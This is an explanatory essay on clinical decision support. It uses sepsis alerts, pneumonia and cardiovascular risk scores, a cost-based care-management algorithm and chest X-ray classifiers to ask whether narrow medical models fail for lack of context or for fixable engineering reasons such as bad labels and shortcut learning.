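# Clinical decision support as a test of narrow high-stakes advice

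## What clinical decision support is, and the claim that it fails for want of context

Clinical decision support is software that gives a clinician patient-specific information or advice at the time of a decision. Developers have worked on such tools since the 1970s (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026, *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*). Many hospitals now run them inside the electronic health record, the system that holds a patient's notes, test results and orders. Most are narrow models, each of which predicts or detects one thing from a fixed set of inputs. A general model, such as a large language model or one trained on whole patient records, learns from broad data and can serve many tasks.

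Three common kinds of narrow tool are risk scores, image classifiers and sepsis alerts. A risk score combines a few facts, such as age, blood pressure and laboratory values, into a probability or a point total. An image classifier labels an X-ray, a scan or a tissue slide. A sepsis alert updates each patient's score as new data enter the record and warns staff when the score crosses a threshold. Sepsis is life-threatening organ dysfunction caused by the body's response to an infection, and early treatment is very important.

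A few years ago Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department when an ambulance crew brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's system flagged her for sepsis. Following protocol, the charge nurse told Hart to get her into a room, take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids. Hart then saw a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were failing, and he warned that a large volume of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert, and he refused. A physician who overheard the argument instead ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding volume. This is Hart's account, as told in Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* in February 2026. The hospital would not discuss the case, and AI Incident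 Database's *Incident 1374* (2026) lists the developer of the alert as unknown.

Nothing in the story shows that the alert was wrong, and the woman may well have had sepsis. The dangerous step was the order for fluids, which a protocol had tied to the alert, and one fact visible at the bedside was enough to overturn it. One could describe this equally well as a model that lacked context or as a hospital that tied a prediction to a treatment without first checking for kidney failure. Context here means facts about the patient or the institution that bear on the advice but are not among the model's inputs. Much of the argument about these tools is between those two descriptions, and following it requires understanding a few measures.

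### Measuring a warning

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the condition whom the tool flags, and specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag. Most models produce a score, and the hospital picks the threshold above which the score triggers an alert. Lowering the threshold catches more true cases but raises more false alarms, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

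Researchers usually report the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) to judge a model independently of any one threshold. It is the probability that the model scores a random patient with the condition above a random patient without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

The AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients by risk. Halving every risk the model predicts would leave its AUROC unchanged, because the order of the patients stays the same, but a doctor who acted on the halved risks would undertreat. Calibration is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model is well calibrated, about twenty of every two hundred patients to whom it assigns a 10% risk should have the condition.

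The AUROC is also silent about how rare the condition is, and rarity largely decides what an alert is worth to the person who has to answer it. The measure for that is the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have the condition. It follows from sensitivity, specificity and prevalence, the share of all patients who have the condition:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

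If a condition has a prevalence of 3% and a tool has a sensitivity of 60% and a specificity of 90%, then 30 of every 1,000 patients have the condition, and the tool flags 18 of them. It also wrongly flags 97 of the 970 patients without the condition. Staff therefore receive 115 alerts, and the positive predictive value (PPV) is 18/115, or about 16%. The number needed to evaluate is 1 divided by the PPV, so staff check a little over six flagged patients, on average, to find one real case.

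There are so many false alarms because the healthy group is so large. Even if the tool caught all 30 cases, its PPV would rise only to about 24%. For half the alerts to be true at the original sensitivity, specificity would have to reach about 98%. On a ward where 30% of patients had the condition, the same tool would have a PPV of 72%. For the first sepsis model from Epic Systems, a large vendor of health records, Patel and colleagues list one evaluation with a prevalence of 6.6%, a sensitivity of 33% and a specificity of 83%. From those figures, the formula gives a PPV of 12%, which is what the evaluators reported.

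A low positive predictive value is, by itself, weak evidence that a tool lacks context, because any moderately accurate test for a rare condition will have one. Knowing more about the patient can help only by raising sensitivity or specificity, and the size of that gain has to be measured.

All these figures depend on which patients they came from. Internal validation tests a model on held-back patients from the dataset used to build it, while external validation tests it on patients from another place or time. Models that do well internally often rank patients less well and lose calibration elsewhere, according to *From bedside to bench*, a 2026 article on clinical prediction research. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* cites a review of deep-learning studies in which most models did worse on outside data, and almost a quarter of the studies reported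 a drop of more than 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the Rajpurkar Lab at Harvard tested one AI at 23 hospitals in 12 countries, its error nearly tripled from one hospital to another.

### The claim and the rival diagnosis

The strongest version of the claim about context is that good advice in high-stakes cases needs a model with broad knowledge of the world. The argument is that a clinician on the ward draws on many facts that no designer listed in advance, from how failing kidneys handle fluid to which of the hospital's own laboratory results tend to be unreliable, while a narrow model has only its inputs. The designer can add the missing input after each failure, but the list of facts that might matter is open-ended, so the next failure will come from something nobody thought to add.

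The computer scientist John McCarthy (1984) made an early version of this argument in *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*. His main example was MYCIN, a program that asked a physician questions about a patient with a blood infection or meningitis and then recommended antibiotics. Used as intended, it scored better than medical students, interns and practising physicians, and about as well as specialists. But if the physician entered cholera bacteria in the intestines, MYCIN recommended two weeks of tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would most likely die of cholera long before then. MYCIN had variables for bacteria, symptoms, tests and drugs, but none for illness or death. McCarthy called such systems "brittle", meaning that they were hard to extend beyond their original scope and usually unable to recognise their own limits. His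 successors tend to pass over his concession that MYCIN did reasonably well without common sense as long as its user had some, since a physician would presumably know to treat the diarrhoea.

Li, Reis and colleagues (2025) make the present-day version of this claim in *One Patient, Many Contexts*. They define a contextual error as an output that looks appropriate given the medical record but is flawed because context is missing or misunderstood. They argue that retraining for each new setting will not solve this, because it needs curated data that often underrepresent rare conditions and some groups of patients, and because it can make a model worse at its other tasks. Privacy rules also make it hard to pass a model between hospitals for further training. Co-author Marinka Zitnik of Harvard wrote in a post, reprinted in OncoDaily's *Marinka Zitnik*, that medical AI "fails because it lacks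 context." The article sets out a vision and does not test it. Its criticism also covers large medical models whose training covers far more than MYCIN's rules did, so broader training alone would not satisfy Li, Reis and colleagues. They want models that adjust to a new specialty, population or workflow without retraining.

A competing explanation is that narrow tools fail for ordinary engineering reasons. Karandeep Singh, whose team at Michigan Medicine evaluated Epic's first sepsis model, attributed its poor performance to the labels. According to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, the developers counted as sepsis whatever hospitals billed as sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened. The model therefore learned to predict sepsis that clinicians had already recognised. Knowledge of the world would not have helped,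 because the model was trained to predict the wrong thing.

Besides bad labels, the faults on this view are that hospitals switch a tool on without testing it on their own patients, and that they send its alerts to the wrong person or at a moment when nobody can act on them. *AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety*, a 2026 review, says the cause of failure is often the clinical environment rather than the algorithm. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data*, another review from that year, suggests that the main bottleneck in sepsis prediction may have moved from building models to fitting them into workflow. Neither review quantifies its claim. Still, each fault has a narrow repair: better labels, a local test, or a different route for the alert. Epic's second sepsis model, which each hospital trains on its own records, had AUROCs between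 0.82 and 0.92 across four health systems in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, but its PPV was still low.

The same question comes up in the debate over advanced AI, where some writers propose limited advisory systems as a safer alternative to general ones. Keep The Future Human's *Engineering the future*, a chapter of an essay by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, holds that controllable tools in the hands of human experts can yield almost everything people want from AI, medicine included. But one of its footnotes grants that driving, nominally a narrow task, requires extensive real-world knowledge before a machine can do it reliably enough, which is McCarthy's point again. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) separates breadth from agency. It proposes a system that has a general model of the world but no goals of its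 own, and that only estimates the probabilities of answers to questions. If good advice does need breadth, such a system might supply it without acting on anything. Breadth also appears in proposed legislation. The bill that Sanders and Casar describe in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* defines its target partly by human-level performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks."

### Four kinds of missing context

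"Context" covers several different things, and they do not all call for the same cure.

A model can lack context because it does not use facts already in the patient's chart. Most sepsis models use structured data such as vital signs and laboratory values and skip the written notes, as Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) point out in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. Image tools that take only pixels cannot use written notes either. *Artificial intelligence in pathology* describes PathChat, a model that accepts text along with images. Given a slide of abnormal lymphoid tissue and the note "post-transplant patient", PathChat favoured a disorder that follows transplants over ordinary lymphoma.

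**Institutional facts** concern the hospital's mix of patients, laboratory, and ordering and coding habits. Epic's first sepsis model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more patients with several illnesses and more cancer patients, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

Some relevant facts about a patient are never recorded. Ziad Obermeyer, who studies health algorithms at Berkeley, gave Scientific American the examples of how patients answer questions and how they walk. *Cognitive Overload by Algorithm*, a 2026 article on a simulated emergency in diabetes care, adds a parent's sense of what is normal for their child. The AI in that simulation could recite the guidelines correctly but failed because it lacked data about the patient. A broader model reading the same record would lack these facts too, unless a person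 or sensor captured them first.

**Interpretive knowledge** is missing when the fact is available but the model lacks the medical knowledge to make sense of it. Melissa Beebe, an oncology nurse at UC Davis Medical Center, received a sepsis alert for a patient with leukaemia and was sure it was wrong. Leukaemia can by itself disturb the white-cell count, one of the usual signs of infection. Becker's Hospital Review's *Nurses vs. AI*, summarising a Wall Street Journal story, reports that hospital rules still required her to follow the sepsis protocol unless a physician approved an override. MYCIN's advice on cholera is another example.

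The boundaries are less clear in practice. Kidney failure is normally in the chart, but a patient who has just arrived by ambulance may have no chart at that hospital. In that case, the catheter that Hart saw was unrecorded until someone typed it in.

### The remedies, and a test

From narrowest to broadest, there are four things a hospital or developer can do to the software, and a fifth that leaves the software alone:

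- **More inputs.** Give the narrow model the missing field. This suits unread chart facts that someone can reduce to a number or a yes or no.
- **Local retraining.** Refit the model on the hospital's own past records, with a better label if the old one was bad. Epic's first sepsis model applied the same fixed coefficients everywhere, while the second trains locally against Sepsis-3, the 2016 consensus definition of sepsis, as *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* explains. This is the natural cure for institutional facts.
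- **A language model added to the narrow one.** Shashikumar and colleagues, for example, had a language model search the notes only when the narrow model's score fell in an uncertain range.
- **A general model in place of the narrow one.**
- **The clinician.** Keep the tool as it is and leave the missing context to the person at the bedside, with a workflow that lets that person overrule the alert. McCarthy's concession about MYCIN amounts to this.

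A failure supports the claim that clinical decision support lacks context only if narrower remedies, such as an extra input or retraining, don't fix it and a broader model does. If a narrower remedy fixes the failure, the rival diagnosis was right about it, even if the problem looked like a lack of worldly knowledge. If nothing fixes it, the information was probably never in the record, which is an argument for relying on the clinician.

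The second condition is easy to misjudge. If a language model that reads the notes beats a narrow model that does not, the gain may come entirely from the additional facts rather than from broad knowledge. A fair comparison therefore has to give the narrow model the same facts in whatever form it can use.

By this standard Hart's case is undecided. A rule that checked for dialysis before anyone started fluids might well have been enough, but there is no report that the hospital tried one, or that it tried a broader model. The cholera example is harder to classify. One more rule, telling MYCIN to recommend replacing lost fluid, would have fixed that failure, but McCarthy was not worried about cholera in particular. He would expect similar failures to keep appearing after each repair. Evidence for his view would therefore have to come from a series of failures in which each narrow repair fixes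 its own case but new cases keep appearing at the same rate.

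## Risk scores built from a few variables

The simplest narrow models are risk scores, and a doctor can work some of them out by hand, including CURB-65, a score for pneumonia. Lim, van der Eerden and colleagues (2003) presented it in *Defining Community Acquired Pneumonia Severity on Presentation to Hospital*, using data on 1,068 patients in Britain, New Zealand and the Netherlands.

Building a score starts with an outcome. Lim and colleagues chose death within 30 days, which 9% of the patients suffered. The next step is a regression, which finds the weight for each input that makes the predictions fit the recorded outcomes best. For a yes-or-no outcome the usual form is logistic regression:

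ln(p / (1 − p)) = b0 + b1x1 + b2x2 + ...

Here p is the probability of death, each x is an input (1 if the patient has the feature, 0 if not) and each b is a weight. The left side is the log-odds. Being 65 or older multiplied the odds of death by 3.5, so its weight is ln 3.5, or about 1.25. A patient with a 10% risk has log-odds of about −2.2. Adding 1.25 for age gives −0.95, which is a risk of 28%.

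Designers usually round the weights to whole points so that the score is easier to add up in an emergency department. CURB-65 gives one point each for new confusion, blood urea above 7 mmol/l, a breathing rate of 30 or more a minute, a systolic blood pressure below 90 or a diastolic pressure of 60 or lower, and an age of 65 or over. Suppose a woman of 72 arrives alert, with a urea of 9, a breathing rate of 24 and a blood pressure of 118/58. She scores 3, with points for age, urea and diastolic pressure. In the data behind the score, 0.7% of patients with no points died, against 17% of those with three and 57% of those with five. The last step is to set thresholds for action. Doctors who use CURB-65 commonly treat patients with 0 or 1 at home and admit those with 3 or more, so this woman would be admitted.

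Rounding throws information away, since her diastolic pressure of 58 earns the same point as one of 35. On average the loss is small. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare*, Caruana, Lou and colleagues (2015) replaced the continuous measurements in a much larger pneumonia model with ranges that medical experts had chosen, and the AUROC fell by only about 0.01. The facts a score leaves out are a bigger worry. CURB-65 does not record whether 58 is this woman's normal pressure, whether she can keep tablets down, or whether anyone at home can look after her.

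### Formulas against expert judgement

Psychologists were arguing about this long before hospitals had computers. In the 1940s Gordon Allport objected to predicting what one person will do from the record of a group. He argued that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, a particular delinquent from a broken home does not necessarily have an 80% chance of reoffending. Paul Meehl of the University of Minnesota quoted the objection in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), then asked whether clinical judgment or statistical prediction gets more cases right.

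About 20 comparisons existed by then, and the formula matched or beat the experts in every one. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) extended the count to 136 studies over a wide range of subjects. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 of them and the experts in 8, with the other 64 roughly even. The full meta-analysis, *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000), found that formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Neither the type of expert nor the amount of experience changed the result much. When the two are equally accurate, the formula still has a practical advantage because it costs almost nothing to run.

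Meehl himself supplied the best-known objection to relying on formulas. Suppose an equation gives a 90% probability that a certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then the professor's doctor mentions that he has just broken his leg. Nobody would stick with the equation. Its designer had no reason to include a variable for broken legs, because they are too rare in any dataset for a regression to give them a sensible weight. Thirty years later, McCarthy made much the same complaint about the program MYCIN.

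An expert who can overrule a formula should beat it, provided that the expert overrules it only for "broken legs", facts that anyone can check and that nearly settle the question. Experts seem to be bad at this. Leli and Filskov (1984) compared a statistical rule with clinicians at diagnosing progressive brain dysfunction from intelligence tests. The rule got 83% of new cases right, inexperienced clinicians 63% and experienced ones 58%. When the clinicians could also see the rule's answer, the inexperienced group improved to 68% and the experienced group to 75%, but both would have done better by copying it. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed this work in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions. Most reasons for overruling a formula are less certain and less decisive than a broken leg.

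These comparisons are weaker evidence about missing context than the totals suggest. Leli and Filskov gave the clinicians and the rule the same test results, so the clinicians could not have noticed a decisive fact that the rule lacked, like Meehl's broken leg. Grove and Meehl attributed the 8 studies that the experts won partly to chance and partly to the experts having more information than the formula. But extra information often did not help. In the 2000 meta-analysis, the formulas' advantage was larger when the experts had interviewed the person. The dialysis catheter that Adam Hart saw in Nevada meets Meehl's standard because it was plain to see and bore directly on whether to give fluids. It is a good argument for letting a nurse stop a protocol over a fact like that, but a much weaker one for letting staff adjust every score as they see fit.

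### A score that went out of date

Even a score with sensible inputs becomes inaccurate when the patients change. For decades American doctors have used formulas to estimate a healthy person's risk of cardiovascular disease and decide who should take drugs to prevent it. The pooled cohort equations, published in 2013, predict the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke. They are based on older cohort studies whose participants were mostly Black or White. *Combination of Cardiovascular, Kidney, and Metabolic Diseases in a Syndrome Named Cardiovascular-Kidney-Metabolic* notes that Americans now smoke less, have lower blood lipids and are more likely to take drugs for high blood pressure than when those studies were done. As a result, the equations now predict too many heart attacks.

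*PREVENT and PCE Models for Estimating ASCVD Risk Stratified by Statin Exposure* (Lee, Onwuzurike and colleagues, 2025) measured the error in 193,885 members of a Californian health plan, followed for ten years from 2013. Among people whose risk the pooled cohort equations put at 10% or more, the average prediction was 16.8%, but only 8.0% had a heart attack or stroke. The equations still ranked people about as well as the PREVENT equations that replaced them, with a C-statistic (a version of the AUROC for events that happen over time) of 0.725 against 0.723. The error was therefore almost entirely in calibration. *Performance of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations* compared the two sets of equations in 298,276 other patients and found that the older ones substantially overestimated risk in every racial and ethnic group.

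The replacement, PREVENT, is also a regression. Khan, Matsushita and colleagues (2024), in *Development and Validation of the American Heart Association's PREVENT Equations*, fitted new weights to 25 datasets with 3.3 million adults and tested them on 3.3 million more from 21 other datasets. They added kidney function to the inputs and dropped race. The other inputs are age, smoking, blood pressure, cholesterol, diabetes and medication, and women and men have separate equations. The outcomes now include heart failure alongside heart attack and stroke, and the equations allow for the chance that a person dies of something else first. In the test datasets, the slope of observed against predicted risk was 1.03 for women and 0.94 for men, where 1 is ideal.

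PREVENT gives far fewer people a risk of 10% or more than the older equations did. In the Californian data it put 9,080 people in that group, and 11.6% of them had an event, close to the 12.0% it predicted. The counts and rates that Lee and colleagues report imply that the older equations put roughly 40,000 people from the same data in that group. The change affects treatment because guidelines base drug recommendations on these risks. Khan, Greenland and colleagues (2026) report in *Criteria to Assess the Predictive and Clinical Utility of Novel Models* that the 2025 American guideline on high blood pressure recommends drugs for people with mildly raised pressure if their PREVENT risk is at least 7.5%.

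Newer data, one extra routine blood test and better statistics corrected most of the drift without a broader model. Adding a urine test for protein, a measure of long-term blood sugar and an index of neighbourhood deprivation helped little on average, raising the C-statistic by only 0.004 for women and 0.005 for men. But the urine test mattered a lot for the small group with heavy protein loss, a sign of kidney damage. The model seriously underestimated their risk without the test, and adding it brought the calibration slope from 1.39 to 1.05. A regression can handle this kind of broken leg because enough people have the condition to estimate a weight for it. An average gain is therefore a poor guide to how much a missing fact matters for the patient it applies to.

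A score refitted to one population can still be inaccurate in another, though. In *Validation and Recalibration of PCE, China-PAR, and PREVENT Models*, a 2026 study of nearly 80,000 Chinese adults, the pooled cohort equations overestimated men's risk by 34.9% and PREVENT underestimated it by 29.4%. The study then recalibrated both, but simple recalibration may not always be enough. *Heterogeneous competing causes of death and transportability of the PREVENT equations* (2026) reports that PREVENT underestimates risk in Black patients, poorer groups, veterans and people with Medicaid or no insurance. It proposes that this happens because PREVENT groups all non-cardiovascular deaths together, so its allowance for them is wrong where overdose, suicide and injury kill an unusually large share of people. On this account, the usual recalibration cannot correct the error. If this is right, the missing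 context is the population's mix of causes of death, and the likely remedy is a more detailed statistical model of those causes.

Treatment causes a different kind of error. Nearly half the people in the Californian study filled at least one prescription for a statin, a cholesterol-lowering drug, during the ten years. Among those who never did, PREVENT underestimated risk. Where it gave a risk between 7.5% and 10%, the average prediction was 8.6%, but 13.5% had an event. The older equations came closer for these untreated people. Lee and colleagues argue that a doctor deciding whether to start a statin needs to know the risk without one, but many of the people whose data were used to build PREVENT went on to take one. The true gap is probably smaller than their figures, because people who had an early heart attack had little time to start a statin first and so counted as untreated. The same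 problem affects any score that doctors act on, because their treatment changes the outcomes in the data used to build the next score.

### Asthma that seemed to protect

In the mid-1990s an American research project tested whether machine learning could predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the others at home. One method produced explicit rules, including one that a history of asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. Caruana and colleagues explain that hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than pneumonia patients in general. The pattern was real, but a hospital that relied on it to send people with asthma home would have taken away the intensive care that lowered their risk.

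The project's most accurate models were neural networks, which reached an AUROC of 0.86 on one dataset, against 0.77 for logistic regression. But the researchers judged them too risky for patients. They reasoned that if the rule-based method had learned the asthma pattern, the networks had certainly learned it too, along with others that nobody could see. Pregnant women, for example, might also get aggressive care and so look safe to send home. Logistic regression had also learned the asthma pattern, but the researchers could correct it by changing one weight from negative to positive, or to zero.

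Caruana and colleagues later returned to one of the datasets, with 14,199 patients and 46 inputs, and fitted a model that adds up a separate curve for each input and a few curves for pairs of inputs. Anyone can inspect and redraw each curve. The model's AUROC was 0.857, slightly better than the 0.846 of a random forest, which is much harder to inspect. Asthma again appeared to lower the risk, and so did chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain, two patterns the original project had missed. The researchers suspected that these patients, too, did better because they received earlier and more aggressive care.

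The model's inputs included the patient's asthma but not the treatment that followed. That treatment has not happened yet when the doctor decides on admission, so no extra input could supply it. Local retraining would again make asthma appear to lower risk at any hospital that treats asthma patients well. Editing the weight does fix the problem, which supports the rival view that it was an engineering fault. The model was designed to predict who dies under usual care, but the doctor needs to know who would die if sent home. Caruana (2022) makes the same distinction in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, where he says the unrepaired model is good for health insurers but needs repair before it guides treatment.

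The repair still depended on people's medical knowledge. Someone had to know that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, and the records could not show by how much, because so few of these patients had gone without intensive care. A weight of zero still underestimates the risk for patients with asthma, because it treats them as average. Wheezing and chronic lung disease are separate inputs and may carry part of the same signal. McCarthy would also point to the two other patterns found twenty years later. Each was as easy to repair as the first, but only after a person had noticed it.

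A broader model trained on the same records to predict the same deaths would almost certainly make the same error. Patients with asthma did die less often in those records, and a more powerful model would learn that pattern more exactly and from more indirect clues, much as some sepsis models pick up on treatment that clinicians have already ordered. A language model also trained on medical textbooks could use that broader knowledge to flag the asthma weight as suspicious, as a doctor would, before anyone relies on the narrow model. This check would not by itself supply the missing estimate of risk for patients with asthma who stay at home.

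### Cost as a stand-in for need

The pneumonia researchers had data on death, the outcome they wanted to predict. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial score that instead predicted a substitute for what its users cared about. It used insurance claims to predict each patient's medical costs for the coming year. American health systems use such scores to find patients with complex needs and offer them extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. By industry estimates, these tools cover about 200 million people a year. At the hospital in the study, patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th to their own doctors for a decision.

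The researchers compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients. The score predicted cost well for both groups. In the top 5% of predicted risk, for example, Black patients went on to cost $35,541 on average and White patients $34,059. But it was a poor measure of health. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. This gap arose because about $1,800 less a year is spent on the care of Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. The algorithm did not use race as an input, but this did not prevent the problem. The researchers then simulated a programme in which sicker Black patients replaced healthier White ones until the patients at the cutoff were equally ill. This raised the Black share of those who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%.

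That simulation shows the size of the gap and is not itself a repair. To test one, the researchers trained three new models on the same data in the same way, changing only the label. For each they looked at the patients at or above the 97th percentile:

| Label the model predicts | Black share of the top group | Share of all costs in the top group | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top group |
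|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the Black share of the top group, though that group accounted for somewhat less of the spending. The manufacturer confirmed the original problem in its own national data on 3.7 million patients, where Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. When it kept the inputs and training process but changed the label to a mixture of predicted cost and predicted health, the excess fell 84%, to 7,758.

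This is the clearest case so far for the rival diagnosis, because a better label removed most of the error while the inputs stayed the same. A broader model trained to predict cost from the same records would have reproduced the disparity, because the disparity is in the spending itself. Even a perfect forecast would have ranked equally sick Black patients as less needy. Breadth would help only if someone first changed the target. The improved label counts conditions that a clinician has diagnosed and recorded, so people who see doctors less often will look healthier than they are, and a larger model would share this weakness. Cost models remain in use. MedPath's *Evaluation of AI Cost Prediction Model to Enroll Patients* describes a registered study of one that UCLA Health uses to choose patients for a care-management programme.

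The hospital's procedure also tested Meehl's question. Doctors saw information from the patient's health record and insurance claims alongside the score, and they could enrol the patients they thought would benefit. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. Among patients with similar scores, random selection would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance, and choosing those with the worst predicted health would have given 26.9%. Administrative hurdles also affected enrolment, so these figures may understate how much the doctors noticed. Still, the doctors had the missing context and the power to act on it, and they corrected little of an error that changing the score's label would have largely removed.

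## Imaging classifiers

The developers of an image classifier collect labeled pictures, and a neural network finds the patterns of pixels that go with each label. The developers don't choose which facts the classifier uses, unlike the designers of a score such as CURB-65.

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks. Their first layers pass small filters over the picture that respond to edges and textures, and later layers combine the responses into larger shapes. Developers usually start from a network that can already sort ordinary photographs and train it further on medical images. For each X-ray the network produces p, the probability that the patient has the condition. A training program compares p with the label y, which is 1 for a patient with the condition and 0 for one without:

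loss = −[y ln p + (1 − y) ln(1 − p)]

If the label is pneumonia, the loss is about 0.11 when the network gave pneumonia a probability of 90% and about 2.3 when it gave 10%. The program adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss, and repeats this over the whole collection until results on a held-back set of images stop improving.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained a network with almost seven million weights on chest X-rays shrunk to 224 by 224 pixels. The labels came from the radiologists' original reports. For one hospital, the researchers labelled 405 reports by hand, trained a language program on them and used it to label the rest. The program counted an X-ray as positive even if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia only as a possibility.

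During training, the network receives only X-rays and their labels, without the patient's fever, the reason for the scan or the blood results, although doctors diagnose pneumonia only when the symptoms fit the X-ray. Nothing in the training directs the network to the lungs either, so a pattern in the corner of the image lowers the loss just as well if it correlates with the label.

### Classifiers that recognised the hospital

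Zech and colleagues had X-rays from three American sources: 112,120 from the Clinical Center of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), 42,396 from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and 3,807 from a network of hospitals in Indiana. They trained a classifier on the first two and kept Indiana for external validation. Its AUROC was 0.931 on new images from NIH and Mount Sinai combined and 0.815 on the Indiana images.

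Even the higher figure was misleading. The same classifier scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on NIH's. It did better on the mixture because 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images had a pneumonia label, against 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient, without looking at any X-rays, would have scored 0.861 on the mixture.

The researchers trained a network solely to tell the hospitals apart, and it correctly identified more than 99.9% of the images from each. The metal markers that technicians place in the picture to show left and right were a strong clue, but the network could identify the hospital without them. When the researchers divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 regions were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

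The next experiment tested whether pneumonia classifiers exploited this. The researchers assembled groups of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, with an overall pneumonia rate of 5%. The groups differed only in how the pneumonia cases were split between the hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training data (Mount Sinai / NIH) | AUROC on new images from the same two hospitals | AUROC in Indiana |
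|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% / 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% / 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

When pneumonia rates were equal at the two training hospitals, the classifier did about as well in Indiana as it did at those hospitals. When the rates were unequal, it looked better at the training hospitals and did worse in Indiana, whichever training hospital had more pneumonia. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so each figure in the last column is imprecise, but all four groups with unequal rates show the same pattern.

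Researchers call this shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that correlates with the answer in its training data but has no medical link to it. It is an odd kind of missing context, because the classifier had in effect learned a fact about the institution that nobody had given it. That fact was relevant in New York, where most of the X-rays came from patients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, but the style of a metal marker has no bearing on pneumonia in Indiana. Balancing the training data was a narrow repair that removed this shortcut.

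Training on one hospital's own images would not necessarily have been enough. A network distinguished Mount Sinai's ward X-rays from its emergency-department X-rays without error in 6,254 images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency department's images with black and white reversed, which Zech and colleagues discovered only when they went through the images by hand. Pneumonia rates also differed, at 41.1% on the wards and 32.8% in the emergency department.

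A more extreme case arose during the COVID-19 pandemic, when many teams took X-rays of infected patients from an online collection, much of it cropped from journal figures, and X-rays of uninfected patients from an older archive such as NIH's. Every difference between the two sources therefore matched the diagnosis perfectly. In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) trained classifiers in the same way and found that they lost half of their predictive performance on images from the Valencia region of Spain. A classifier trained on the Spanish images also did much worse on images from elsewhere, even though its positive and negative cases came from the same region.

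DeGrave and colleagues then swapped the markers for left and right between the X-rays of one infected and one uninfected patient. The classifier's odds of COVID-19 rose about a million-fold for the uninfected patient and fell about 280-fold for the infected one. Moving an uninfected patient's shoulders to the top corners of the image, where they tended to appear in the positive collection, raised the odds about 700-fold. Almost none of 1,000 swaps of random patches of the same size had as large an effect.

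Testing at a new hospital exposes many shortcuts but not all. DeGrave and colleagues found that networks could identify a patient's sex and the direction of the X-ray beam in images from hospitals they had not trained on. If men have higher infection rates in both places, a classifier can use sex as a shortcut and still pass external validation. Zech and colleagues note that many NIH images labeled pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, show the chest tube that treats it. A classifier that detects tubes could do well at any hospital and still miss untreated patients in the emergency department. Treatment also produced the asthma pattern in the pneumonia records.

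DeGrave and colleagues tried simpler networks, but the gap between hospitals remained. A popular technique that trains a network to ignore where its images came from cannot work when the source and the diagnosis coincide, because ignoring one means ignoring the other. Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable* quotes Joseph Janizek as saying that new architectures had "a limited impact", while better data had a very sizable one. He and DeGrave recommend that every participating hospital supply both positive and negative cases, that clinicians help look for likely shortcuts, and that developers audit a model before anyone uses it elsewhere, though they do not think these steps are sufficient.

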